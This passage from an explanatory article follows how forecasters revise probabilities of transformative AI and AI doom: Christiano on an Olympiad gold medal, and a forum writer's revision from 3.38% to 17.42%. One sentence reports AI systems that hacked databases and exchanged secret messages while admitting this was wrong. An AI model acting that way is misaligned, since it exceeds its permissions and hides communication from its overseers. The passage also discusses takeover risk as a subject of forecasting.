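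Several people thought a factor of 2 was too much. One commenter would have shifted trust by about 5% after a gold, partly because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that a small update would be reasonable. He described the forecast as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little to do with their deeper disagreements, such as whether AI progress will be gradual. They had looked for questions that would test those disagreements, but found none on which they clearly disagreed.

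He did say how a gold medal would change his views, which is rarer and more useful than the bet. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. If gold had an 8% chance, then to be consistent he had to drop from 25% to about 23.7% if there was no medal. The medal therefore mattered much more to his forecast of when AI would transform the world than to whether he or Yudkowsky is right about catastrophe.

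### From 3.38% to 17.42%

In 2025, a forum writer published a 3.38% probability of AI doom after a live debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a show on the subject. Shapira uses a list of 11 claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Unaligned ASI [artificial superintelligence] will spare us." In his view, anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. The probabilities the writer gave these claims implied a 37.5% chance of doom. That seemed far too high to the writer, who cut it to 3.38% to allow for other considerations.

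A year later, the writer reviewed the claims again. AI progress had made it even less plausible that AGI was far off. Systems that hacked into databases and exchanged secret messages while admitting this was wrong had slightly weakened the idea that intelligence brings moral goodness. Both changes made doom more likely. But a series of smaller incidents had caught the attention of companies and governments, so the writer was more hopeful that people could identify and stop a misaligned AGI, and now gave this a 30% chance. Most of the other claims stayed as they were. The new total was 42.22%.

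The writer is hopeful because they think the incidents have disproved the fear that AI would jump from harmless to lethal with no warning. The incidents do show that some warnings arrive early, but they came from systems too weak to take over, and a later jump could still leave people too little time to respond.

The writer then changed how to adjust the total. The first version had lowered it because earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed and because AI companies and officials seemed calm. The second dropped both reasons. Most past prophets of doom weren't experts in the technology they feared, the writer now argued, and the companies were no longer calm. The only remaining adjustment was to give 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median was a 0.88% chance by 2050 of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity:

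60% × 0.88% + 40% × 42.22% = 17.42%

About 12 of the 14 percentage points of increase came from the change of method, and only about two from what the writer had learned about the 11 claims. The new formula would have given 15.5% even with the old 37.5%. The writer says that the method made most of the difference, and calls the 60% weight on the superforecasters largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9.1%.

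The writer lowered that weight partly because superforecasters had given the Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance, though that forecast was about capabilities, not catastrophe. The combined figure also mixes two outcomes, since a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. Using the same formula for any third estimate would make it much easier to see what another year of evidence had changed.
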